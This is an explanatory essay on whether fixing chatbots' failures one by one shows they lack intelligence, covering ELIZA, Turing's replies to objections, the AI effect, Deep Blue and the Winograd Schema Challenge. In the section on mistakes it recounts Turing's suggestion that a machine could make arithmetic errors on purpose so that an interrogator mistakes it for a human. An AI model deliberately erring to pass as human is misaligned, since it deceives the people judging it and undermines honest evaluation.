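# Does fixing a chatbot's failures one by one show that it lacks real intelligence?

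## What is the argument that a patched chatbot is still unintelligent?

Since the first chatbot appeared in the 1960s, critics have concluded from chatbots' silly mistakes that the programs are not intelligent. The makers often correct these mistakes, but critics hold that the corrections show nothing, since new mistakes are easy to find. Defenders complain that the critics are moving the goalposts by replacing a test of intelligence with a harder one after a machine has passed it.

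The argument depends largely on whether a correction is a patch or a general improvement. A patch corrects one known failure and its near copies, but little else. A general improvement also corrects failures that nobody had pointed out or trained for. You can't tell which kind was made by checking only the question the chatbot used to get wrong.

"Intelligence" in this dispute means general intelligence, the ability to do well across a wide and open range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has any experiences at all, is a separate question. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, also leaves consciousness out of what he calls intelligence.

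### ELIZA, the Turing test and language models

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the words "machine" and "think", so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual version today, a judge questions a person and a machine by text and must say which is which.

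Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and explained how it works in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program scans the user's sentence for keywords, each of which has a rank, and bases its reply on the highest-ranked one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" can outrank "I", so ELIZA prints a question about who in particular the user has in mind. Each keyword has templates that cut the sentence into pieces and rules that put some of the pieces into a stock phrase. For example, one template and its rule turn any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH". If the sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a filler such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

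A script is a set of keywords and rules. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that setting because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. He reported that some users were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a human.

ELIZA still does surprisingly well at passing for human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a program side by side, usually for five minutes. They took ELIZA for the human 23 percent of the time and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 21 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 reached 73 percent when instructed to play a particular character and 36 percent without those instructions. Nobody thinks ELIZA is more capable than GPT-4o. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, said that the test is increasingly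 "measuring humanlikeness". A score on it therefore does little to settle whether a chatbot is intelligent, and critics and defenders argue mostly about particular failures.

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, not a set of keyword rules. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The network contains adjustable values called parameters. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* calls them "numerical knobs" and puts their number in the hundreds of billions. At each training step, the network predicts the next word or piece of a word in some text. The training software compares the prediction with what actually comes next, then adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation a little more probable. After a very large number of steps, the network can continue almost any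 text, one piece at a time.

### The ELIZA 2.0 example

The blogger Scott Alexander published the example in June 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, where he argued mostly for the other side. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had published lists of simple questions that OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander tried the questions on a newer model and got much better results. But he said this did not prove Marcus wrong, and he used ELIZA to explain why.

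Alexander imagined that people still used ELIZA. He would object that it had no true intelligence, and he might point out that it does not keep track of where it is in a conversation. If someone types "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long exchange, it simply greets them back. A year later, the makers could easily release ELIZA 2.0, which tracks the length of the conversation and responds to a "Hello" halfway through by asking why the user is doing that. Alexander allowed that the upgrade might even do this "organically", without anyone hand-coding the behaviour to meet his complaint. He wrote that one could still justifiably say, "This chatbot, while slightly less dumb, still has nothing like ...".

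The example is fair to the real program. In the DOCTOR script that Weizenbaum printed with his paper, the rule for the keyword HELLO does not depend on anything said earlier. It has a single template, which matches any sentence, and a single reply: "How do you do, please state your problem".

The same script shows how little work a patch would have taken. When a rule has several replies, ELIZA uses them in order. Under the rule for the keyword NAME, ELIZA responds to the first mention of names by printing that it is not interested in them, and to the second with "I've told you before, I don't care about names". Adding a second reply under HELLO, such as "You have greeted me already", would have produced a passable ELIZA 2.0. The patch would soon have failed, because ELIZA returns to the first reply after using the last, so a third hello would bring back the opening greeting. A user who first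 said hello after an hour of conversation would also get the opening greeting, and "Good morning" would not trigger the rule at all.

Weizenbaum expected people to make such changes. He named ELIZA after the flower girl in *Pygmalion* because a "teacher" could keep improving its language. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, got the original code running again and found a teaching mode that lets a user add or change rules during a conversation. In their sample session, they patch ELIZA by adding a rule for "hi". It works until they type "hi to all my friends". The keyword "my" ranks higher, so ELIZA prints only "YOUR FRIENDS". When they raise the rank of "hi" to 9 and retype the sentence, the new rule applies.

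### Two arguments that critics run together

When a critic dismisses a corrected chatbot, two different arguments are usually in play. One concerns the failure and the other the correction. The argument from failure runs as follows:

1. A system with real intelligence would not fail at this task.
2. This chatbot fails at it.
3. Therefore this chatbot lacks real intelligence.

The argument from patching starts after the makers have done their work:

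1. A system with real intelligence would have managed the task without a correction aimed at it.
2. The new version manages the task only because its makers aimed a correction at it.
3. Therefore the new version's success is no evidence of real intelligence.

The conclusion of the argument from failure follows from its premises, but the first premise is doubtful because intelligent people fail at easy tasks too. The argument also applies only to the version of the chatbot it was made for. Once ELIZA 2.0 handles the greeting, it no longer fails at the task, and the critic has to find another task or another argument. But handling the greeting does not show that ELIZA 2.0 is intelligent, because doing so is at most necessary for intelligence, as a pulse is for good health.

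The argument from patching supports less than critics tend to conclude from it. A success can fail to be evidence for intelligence without being evidence against it. To conclude that the new version is "still unintelligent", a critic must also assume that the old version was unintelligent and that nothing else important changed. Both assumptions are easy to grant when the fix is a hand-written rule for "hello". Alexander's word "organically" complicates this. If nobody aimed a correction at the greeting, the argument from patching loses a premise, yet his verdict on ELIZA 2.0 still seems right. The verdict must therefore rest on something else, most obviously that the achievement is small, since keeping track of a conversation's length was never much of a sign of intelligence, however a program gained the ability.

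A critic who uses both arguments can be accused of always counting failures against the machine and never counting successes in its favour. Marcus's answer is to treat each failure as a symptom of a missing part. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), he granted that newer models had fixed some of his examples, but saw no reason to think that anyone had fixed the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". If that part is missing, the next model should fail on new questions of the same kind. He offered to bet that, if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, he and his collaborator Ernest Davis would find plenty of such failures within a day of getting access to it.

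Three years later, Marcus made the complaint about patches more bluntly. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), he wrote that developers can build extra training data for any specific known problem, and that the field is full of "Band-Aid solutions that work for one problem, and not the next". He also wrote that counterexamples will be much harder to find when machines really have general intelligence, and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. His position is better than either of the numbered arguments because events can refute it.

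The argument still has a weakness. In the same essay, Marcus warned that an observer can rarely infer much about a mechanism from a single output, because different mechanisms can produce the same answer. He meant this as a caution about successes, but it also applies to failures. One wrong sum about cookies on plates does not by itself show that any part is missing, or which part it would be.

### The defenders' counter-argument

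Defenders reply with the track record. Their argument, too, fits in three lines:

1. Critics have repeatedly named tasks that a machine could not do without real intelligence.
2. Each time, a later machine of the same general kind did the task.
3. Therefore a later machine of the same general kind will do the next task that critics name.

Alexander described the history as a cycle. A company releases an impressive system, and someone, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says that these need true intelligence. A bigger system of the same sort then does them, and the objectors move to slightly less trivial tasks. In 2025, after winning a bet that an image generator would learn to follow at least three out of five intricate picture requests, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that "so far" AI had accomplished every task said to need true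 intelligence, and had done it "with better pattern-matching".

"Every" is a slight exaggeration. Some of Marcus's examples remained unsolved in Alexander's own 2022 retest, and his 2025 post ends with a harder picture request that the winning model still got wrong. Even so, the record is a good reason to distrust anyone who declares a current failure permanent.

Past fixes are a weaker reason to expect a machine without such failures. Even if some later model corrects each failure, there may never be one model that corrects them all, just as every whole number has a larger one but there is no largest whole number. Both sides' forecasts can therefore come true, with makers fixing each failure that critics name and critics still finding new ones. In his reply to Marcus, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Alexander turned down the bet on GPT-4 because he too expected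 Marcus and Davis to find many problems.

The defender needs the supply of failures to run low, and Alexander used a thought experiment to argue that it could. He imagined a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for scoring systems, that contained every reasoning problem anyone might put to a human. If GPT-2 got 20 percent of it right and GPT-3 got 40, he asked, why should some later model not get 100? The percentages are made up and nobody could write such a benchmark, but the question still challenges Marcus's position, because he agreed that each model was better than the last and, Alexander complained, could not point to any specific kind of problem that such models would never solve.

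### From ELIZA's rules to retrained networks

The suspicion about patches in ELIZA largely applies to language models too. If a question has been public for a year, a right answer to it is weak evidence of intelligence, because the developers may have targeted that question. Training examples written to fix a known failure serve the same purpose as a new rule in ELIZA's teaching mode, and Marcus pointed out that outsiders cannot rule this out while companies keep their training data secret. Developers can also add a rule directly, by putting a filter or a written instruction into the harness, the software around the model.

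The effects of a fix are much harder to see in a retrained network than in DOCTOR, however. DOCTOR fills about two printed pages, so anyone can look up the ranks of "hi" and "my", see why one rule beat the other, and work out which sentences a change will affect. Retraining a network alters an enormous number of parameters at once, and answers change on tasks nobody had in mind, sometimes for the worse. When Davis put the full set of his and Marcus's old questions to an updated GPT-3, Marcus reported that some wrong answers had become right but that there was also backsliding, meaning that the newer model failed questions the older one had answered correctly. The premise that a correction changed nothing else of importance is therefore safe for a rule about "hello", but it may be false for a retrained model, which could have become better or worse at other tasks.

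ELIZA's critics could also examine the program itself. Weizenbaum remarked that once somebody explains a program plainly, the observer moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios, and he wrote his paper to cause that change. The limits on ELIZA's "understanding", he wrote, come from the program and not from the script, so no new rule can remove them. For him the crucial test of understanding was the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told, and ELIZA discards nearly everything the user types. If a user mentions being unmarried and later speaks of his wife, ELIZA cannot connect the two remarks. Because this argument rests on how ELIZA works and not on particular mistakes, correcting its greetings does not answer it.

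No one has made a comparable case against language models, whose workings are mostly hidden. Alexander wrote of trained networks that "we don't know how they do this", and that he and Marcus were both speculating from the problems the networks could and could not solve. When Marcus says that the limits of language models are inherent, he is making the kind of claim that Weizenbaum made about ELIZA. But Weizenbaum could read ELIZA's code, while Marcus has to infer how a model works from its answers.

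## How did Turing answer lists of things machines cannot do?

Turing answered critics of machine intelligence before chatbots existed, mostly in a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory (*Intelligent Machinery*), the 1950 paper that introduced his test, and a BBC radio discussion from January 1952. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) includes all three. In them, he addressed two complaints that critics still make: that no machine will ever do some particular thing, and that a machine deserves no credit for what somebody has made it do. He replied to the complaint about credit that people are also corrected from outside, by parents and teachers, and that we call this education.

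### The list of disabilities

In the 1950 paper, Turing grouped some of the objections under the title "Arguments from Various Disabilities". In each, the objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but insists that nobody will ever make machines that do X. Some of Turing's examples of X are character traits, such as kindness, initiative, a sense of humour and knowing right from wrong. Others include falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly, making mistakes, thinking about themselves, behaving in as many different ways as a person does, and doing something really new.

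Turing remarked that people usually offer no support for claims that machines cannot do certain things, and he guessed that the claims come from the machines people have seen. A man has seen thousands of machines. They were ugly, each served one narrow purpose and was useless for a slightly different one, and none of them behaved in many different ways, so he concludes that machines in general must be like this. Turing called this "scientific induction", meaning reasoning from observed cases to a general rule, and thought that people mostly did it without noticing. It can mislead when the observed cases are not representative. Most English children, he wrote, decide in the same way that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits people had noticed came from the tiny storage capacity of the machines they had seen, and later machines could have more.

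This diagnosis fits a critic who has watched chatbots fail and concludes that no chatbot could succeed. It fits Marcus less well, because he gives a reason for his prediction, which is that chatbots lack a model of the world. Refuting a bad argument that machines cannot do something also doesn't show that they can, and Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view. His warning about samples applies to the defenders too, since Alexander's record of models doing one supposedly impossible task after another is also an induction from only a few years and a few kinds of machine.

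Turing also answered some of the items individually. He wrote that someone might manage to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. He argued that a machine solving an equation has, in a sense, that equation as the subject of its thought, and that a machine could be the subject of its own thought in the same sense. It might help to write its own programs or predict the effects of a change in its own structure. He also said that the complaint that machines lack variety of behaviour is just a way of saying that they cannot have much storage. But more storage does not guarantee more varied behaviour. A program that stores a railway timetable can give thousands of different answers, all of them about trains.

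### Mistakes

One objection Turing answered was that machines cannot make mistakes, which seems odd now that critics collect chatbots' mistakes. He first took it to mean that a judge in his test might recognise the machine by its perfect arithmetic. He replied that the machine could make mistakes deliberately. In a sample exchange earlier in the paper, the answer to 34957 plus 70764 comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred.

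Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion happens when the machine works as designed but its output is false under the meaning we give it. A machine that only typed "0 = 1" would make errors of conclusion even with no fault. A machine that drew general conclusions from a limited number of cases can also make them, since that method sometimes leads to false results.

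When a language model gets an arithmetic problem about cookies wrong, the computer running it has usually carried out each step correctly. There is then no faulty component to replace, so the developers have to change what the model does when it is working properly.

For every digital computer, there is some question it cannot answer correctly, however often its makers repair it. Turing had helped to prove this in the 1930s, and his 1950 paper discusses it as "the mathematical objection". One such question describes a second machine and asks whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. One way to construct such a question for a machine M is to design a second machine, D, that ignores its input and computes how M would answer "Will D ever answer yes?" D then answers yes if M would say no, and never answers if M would say yes. M must therefore give a wrong answer about D or no answer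 at all. M's makers can patch it by storing the correct answer about D, but the patched M is a new machine, and the same method produces a new D that defeats it.

Turing granted that catching a machine out in this way gives people a feeling of superiority, but he didn't think the feeling was worth much. Nobody had shown that human minds are free of such limits, and each victory is over only one machine, with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines". A cleverer machine might answer the question that this one couldn't.

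The result means that even the most capable computer anyone could build would fail to answer some question correctly, so finding another failure after every patch can't by itself show that a machine is unintelligent. But writing such a question requires knowing exactly how the machine works, whereas a child could answer many of the questions that chatbots get wrong. Critics therefore have to show that failures are easy to find and that the questions are easy for people.

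### Why describing the method makes no impression

Turing found that explaining how a machine could do one of the things on the list made little impression, because people thought that the method, whatever it was, must be mechanical and so was "really rather base". An objector who responds this way has moved from claiming that no machine could do X, which a machine doing X would refute, to claiming that no machine could do X in a way that deserves respect. No demonstration can refute the second claim if every mechanical method counts as unworthy of respect.

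Turing had already written in the 1948 report that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. If we can explain or predict its behaviour, we are unlikely to think it is intelligent. Two people can therefore disagree about the same object because one of them has found out its rules. Weizenbaum later relied on this when he explained how ELIZA worked so that people would see it as a curiosity.

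Turing gave the best-known version of the idea that people stop calling a process thinking once they understand it in a radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). The other speakers were Max Newman, a mathematician, Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, and Richard Braithwaite, a philosopher who led the discussion. Turing had just sketched how a machine might spot an analogy. He said that if he explained it more fully, his listeners would probably agree that a machine could do all that, but say they wouldn't call it thinking. He argued that once people can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". From this point of view, he said, one "might be tempted to define thinking" as "those mental processes that we don't understand".

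The surviving typescript attributes these words to Turing, but he may not have said exactly this on air. Copeland notes that the BBC script he prints carries a warning that nobody had checked it against the version "as broadcast", and no recording survives. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, all four speakers departed from the original script, Turing most of all.

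People often drop the words "might be tempted", which matter because Turing was describing a habit, not defining thinking. He had said near the start of the discussion that he did not want to give a definition. The habit is an early case of what people now call the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. If the sentence were a definition, it would imply that people would stop thinking on the day neuroscientists finished explaining the brain.

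Newman agreed with Turing that people tend to deny that a machine thinks once they learn how it works. He said people are disappointed to learn that big computers only add, multiply and use the results to decide what to add and multiply next, but that saying "That's not thinking" begs the question. He compared it to looking through binoculars at the pictures on the walls of the old churches in Ravenna and saying that they are only little coloured stones with cement in between.

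A better reason to look at the method, however, is that it can show how few questions a program can answer. Earlier in the discussion, Newman had described a program that finds trains from London to Manchester by checking every train in the timetable. As he understood Turing's test, nobody may "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". But anyone who knows this method also knows that the program will be no help with buses. We have good reason to dismiss a success if the method works for only a few questions, but not merely because it is mechanical. Asking more questions can check how widely the method works.

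Turing himself relied on further questions, noting that an oral examination can show whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", then tries "a winter's day", and then points out that Christmas is a winter's day. Turing contrasted a machine that could keep answering such questions with one that merely contained a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

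### Lovelace's objection

Long before Turing, Ada Lovelace made a version of the complaint that a machine deserves no credit for what people make it do. In notes to her 1843 translation of a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

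Turing thought Lovelace could say only that she had no evidence of originality in machines like the Analytical Engine. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have mimicked any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the engine could have too, though this doesn't show that any can. Turing also asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed that a teacher planted.

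Another form of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he made his predictions in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from his own creative act and was no credit to the machine. But he said that a surprise from a person or a book would also depend on such an act. He blamed the objection on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

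Surprise is weak evidence of intelligence, as an example in Turing's own paper illustrates. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Hardly anyone would call that program intelligent. Turing's reply about surprise refutes the claim that makers foresee everything their machines will do, but someone criticizing a patch needs to claim only that the makers foresaw the patched answer.

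Newman stated the critic's case more exactly in 1952. Jefferson had said he couldn't see how a machine could tell Newman or Turing that it disliked their program and would have nothing to do with it. Newman answered that a programmer could easily make a machine print those words, but that the result would have "an artificial and ad hoc air" and look like a trick. It reminded him of Bible passages that had worried him as a boy, in which somebody does something to fulfil a prophecy. "But yet it's hard to pin down what you want", he added. Jefferson said he wanted the machine to reject the problem because it offended the machine in some way.

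This is the argument from patching, made fourteen years before Weizenbaum published ELIZA. Jefferson had named one sentence as an example of a disposition that would show itself in many situations, including ones he had not thought of. A program that just prints the sentence reproduces his example without having the disposition.

### Teacher and pupil

In the 1948 report, Turing considered the objection that any intelligence in a machine only reflects the intelligence of its maker. He compared this to giving a teacher credit for a pupil's discoveries. A teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but would not claim the discoveries without having told the pupil about them. This exception partly supports the critics, because developers who have put an answer into a chatbot deserve the credit for it.

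Turing used "interference" for changes that people make to a machine from outside. These range from "screwdriver interference", which means replacing parts, to "paper interference", which means giving the machine information that alters its behaviour. He did not think the two differed very much for a universal computer, because a new program can do as much as a new part. People receive interference almost constantly, from conversation and from whatever they see and hear. Copeland quotes Turing's description of an infant's cortex as "an unorganised machine" that suitable "interfering training" could organise.

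The first premise of the argument from patching is that a system with real intelligence would not have needed the correction. Turing's comparison shows that this is false as a general rule. Children need specific corrections to their spelling, sums and manners, and nobody concludes that they are unintelligent.

In 1950 Turing proposed writing a program that was like a child's mind and then educating it, partly because writing an intelligent program by hand would take too long. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day and guessed that a machine would need no more than about a thousand million binary digits to play his imitation game well. He reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

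To improve the child machine, the experimenter would try one version, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help. His plan therefore included repairing the machine as well as teaching it.

The lessons would use rewards, which make the machine more likely to repeat what it just did, and punishments, which make it less likely to. In an experiment in the 1948 report, the machine started with gaps in its table of instructions. When it reached a gap, it chose an action at random and wrote it in provisionally. A "pain" signal erased the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent.

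Teaching by reward and punishment alone is very slow. Each signal can distinguish only two possibilities, so *n* signals can pick out one lesson from at most 2ⁿ. Turing imagined that a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up "very sore indeed". He therefore wanted the teacher to also give instructions in a language. The machine might store that the teacher has said "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. It would infer that it should do its homework, and it would be built to act on that conclusion.

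Turing thought that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which makes it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. This describes today's trained networks better than it describes ELIZA. Turing's own experiments were modest. He taught a machine a few things, but by a method he called "too unorthodox" for this to count as a real success. In 1952 he said that the machine had learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. When Jefferson asked, "But who was learning, you or the machine?", Turing said he supposed that they both were.

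### Is a patch a kind of lesson?

Turing followed this answer with a standard for judging whether teaching has worked. He expected that once a machine had learned certain things, other things its teacher had planned to teach it would start to happen "without any special teaching being required". He said this certainly happens with an intelligent human mind, and if it doesn't happen with a machine, "there is something lacking in the machine". A critic of patched chatbots could adopt the same standard, since a chatbot that needs a separate correction for every success fails it.

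Newman described a program that is given one chess problem, in which White must force mate in two moves. The program picks a move at random and works out all the consequences. If the move fails, the program reports this and stops. If the move is right, the program also replaces its instruction to choose at random with an instruction to try that move. From then on it solves the problem immediately, although its author need never have known the solution. Newman thought it fair to call this learning, and Jefferson supposed that it was. But Jefferson added that people also apply what they learn about one thing to other problems. Newman's program does not do this, because it learns only what to do in one position.

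The same correction can be a patch for one pupil and an education for another. If a teacher tells two children that seven eights are 56, not 54, one might memorise the answer while the other notices that 56 is eight more than 48 and begins to check the rest of the table in the same way. Because pupils can apply a correction more or less widely, the difference between patching and education looks like one of degree.

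But it also matters who does the generalising. If developers connect a chatbot to a calculator, they correct a vast number of sums that nobody had tested. This improves its arithmetic in general, and anyone who only wants the right answer has no reason to care how the chatbot got it. Still, the developers saw what the wrong sums had in common, and the chatbot may have learned nothing. The developers may have to step in again when it meets another unfamiliar kind of problem, whereas a pupil who can generalise may not need them. Counting corrected answers will not reveal this difference in kind.

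The comparison with a teacher fails in other ways too. Schools keep examination questions secret, and Jefferson remarked that an examination is the only time during learning when we leave pupils to work on their own. Retesting a chatbot on a question a critic has published is more like giving an examination after the questions have leaked.

We know from experience that children apply their lessons to new cases, so a child's right answer after a correction is some evidence of understanding. The two sides disagree about whether chatbots do this too. Turing said only that he was "inclined to believe" that machines would.

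Finally, a child who improves is still the same child, whereas OpenAI made GPT-3 by training a new network much larger than GPT-2. In Turing's plan, GPT-3 would count as another child machine. If it answers a question that GPT-2 got wrong, this does not show that GPT-2 could have learned the answer.

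## When machines pass a test, is it unfair to ask for a harder one?

Whether it is fair to ask for a harder test depends on the old test as well as on the critic's motives. Some tests of intelligence are bad, and a critic who asks for a better one may be right. But some critics would refuse to call a machine intelligent whatever it did, and defenders suspect that most critics are like this. Turing suspected something similar in 1952, when he said that people are tempted to define thinking as the mental processes they don't understand.

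### Evidence for the AI effect

AI researchers have complained for more than fifty years that people dismiss whatever a computer manages to do. The best-known version is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, traced it to 1979, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. That year, the writer Pamela McCorduck described a "chorus of critics" who said "that's not thinking" whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers. Several recent books credit the AI pioneer John McCarthy with "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", but the earliest attribution O'Toole found is from October 2011, just after McCarthy died.

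Most of these sayings are about the name of a research field. O'Toole's example is software for symbolic mathematics, such as factoring polynomials. It began as AI, but researchers made so much progress that they came to treat it as part of the study of algorithms. People can reclassify such a program without changing their minds about whether it is intelligent. McCorduck's remark is about thinking, though, and so is a version that the chess champion Garry Kasparov credited to Tesler in 2017, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". But nobody counted how often critics dismissed a machine and how often they gave it credit.

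*The AI Effect*, published in 2023 by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, reports five studies with 5,111 participants. Santoro and Monin divided human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those that people think are distinctively human, such as humour, beliefs and having a personality. Some participants read an article about advances in AI, while others read one about trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin explained that people who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. In the last study, merely mentioning AI advances produced the effect.

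These ratings measure ideas about being human, not about intelligence. Someone can think love is more essential to being human than logic, and still think that solving a logic puzzle takes intelligence. If people had stopped valuing logic because machines can do it, the ratings of the shared attributes should also have fallen, but they didn't. The experiments therefore support a milder conclusion, that news about AI makes people put more weight on what they think machines lack. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT came out, and people who now use chatbots every day may react differently.

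### When is it fair to revise a test?

Suppose a town's driving test consists only of parking, and a man who ignores red lights passes it. The town can fairly add a drive through traffic, because parking never showed whether anyone could drive safely, and that would be true even if the man had failed. But if the town adds the drive only because the examiner dislikes him, he has good reason to complain.

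Asking for a harder test of machine intelligence is fair if there was a reason, independent of the machine's success, to think that the old test didn't measure what people wanted it to. Reasons that somebody gave before any machine passed are the easiest to trust. A reason found afterwards can also be independent, for example if the machine that passed can't do the other things people expected such a machine to do. But later reasons need more checking, because anyone who looks for a flaw in a test will probably find one.

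A critic can have a good reason to ask for a new test and still have been wrong about the old one. If they claimed that no machine could pass the old test without real intelligence, and now deny that the machine that passed it is intelligent, they have to admit that their claim was false.

### Chess

Hofstadter made a claim of this kind in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he also quoted Tesler. He predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

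In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world chess champion, by three and a half games to two and a half. It examined around 200 million positions a second, following possible moves and replies several turns ahead. It scored the resulting positions with a formula and picked the move that left it best off if Kasparov replied well. It could not hold a conversation about poetry or any other subject.

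The 2024 blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* treats the reaction to Deep Blue as a typical case of moving the bar. According to the post, hardly anyone in 1974 would have said that a person could play chess without being intelligent. After Deep Blue won, people remarked that chess is just a game, and that it is finite and has well-defined rules. These are sensible reasons to doubt that chess measures general intelligence. But everyone who had accepted chess as a test already knew the rules, so they still have to explain why the rules hadn't bothered them before.

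A better reason for giving up the chess test is that Hofstadter's prediction assumed a narrow program could not win, and Deep Blue was a narrow program that won. Even if Kasparov had won the match, we would still know that Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter accepted early that his assumption was wrong. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

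Skill at chess may still be evidence of broader ability in people. A person who becomes a grandmaster has used memory, learning and concentration that are useful elsewhere, whereas IBM's engineers built Deep Blue only to play chess. So it is fair to say that winning at chess is no evidence of general intelligence in a machine built for the game. It would be unfair to add that Deep Blue wasn't really good at chess, or that nobody had ever expected a machine that could win at chess to have broader abilities.

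### Winograd schemas

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, as a replacement for the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. Two of the paper's co-authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped Levesque design the test, and Marcus is also a co-author.

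Each Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. Levesque's standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The question is what is too large, and the answer is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. People get this right without noticing any ambiguity, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

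The examiners choose one sentence from each pair at random, which defeats any shortcut that ignores the word that differs between the two. A program that always picks the most recent noun, for example, will pick the suitcase for both sentences and be right about only one. Its expected score over the whole test is 50 percent, the same as guessing, while people score about 95 percent.

Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve from the meanings of single words or from how often words occur together. In one rejected pair, women stop taking pills because "they" were either pregnant or carcinogenic. That pair is too easy because pills can't be pregnant. In another, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text, so a program could pick the racecar from that alone.

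Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best of them answered 58 percent of 60 pronoun questions of a similar kind correctly. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan's team reached 72.5 percent on the usual set of 273 schema sentences, and that November another team reached 90.1 percent. Both teams used language models trained first on a large amount of general text and then on questions like those in the test.

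Kocijan and colleagues think these models did not have common sense, and several people had given reasons to expect this result years earlier. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and do nothing to solve the problem of understanding. He thought Winograd's type of sentence was only one among thousands, and a prize would attract engineers who wanted to solve just that type. Two months later Ed Hovy, another researcher, guessed that a smart graduate student with the right resources could work out how to solve such sentences, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that scored much better than chance.

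Later work found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke Levesque's rule that word associations shouldn't give away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. A program can solve the "repaired" version by word association, because people often repair roofs and seldom repair trees. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed the high scores to such flawed sentences, lenient scoring, and knowledge and reasoning that the models could pick up from their training text. When they corrected for these things, the models' scores dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to give the right explanation for their choice, or even to pick it from a list. Charles Ortiz and others had suggested in 2013 that the test should ask for explanations to guard against this problem.

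This case meets the standard for fair revision better than chess does, because the doubts came first and later experiments supported them. Marcus and Davis had long argued that language models lack common sense, so the verdict fit their view. But Davis also had to admit that his own test had failed, after writing most of its schemas himself at about three an hour.

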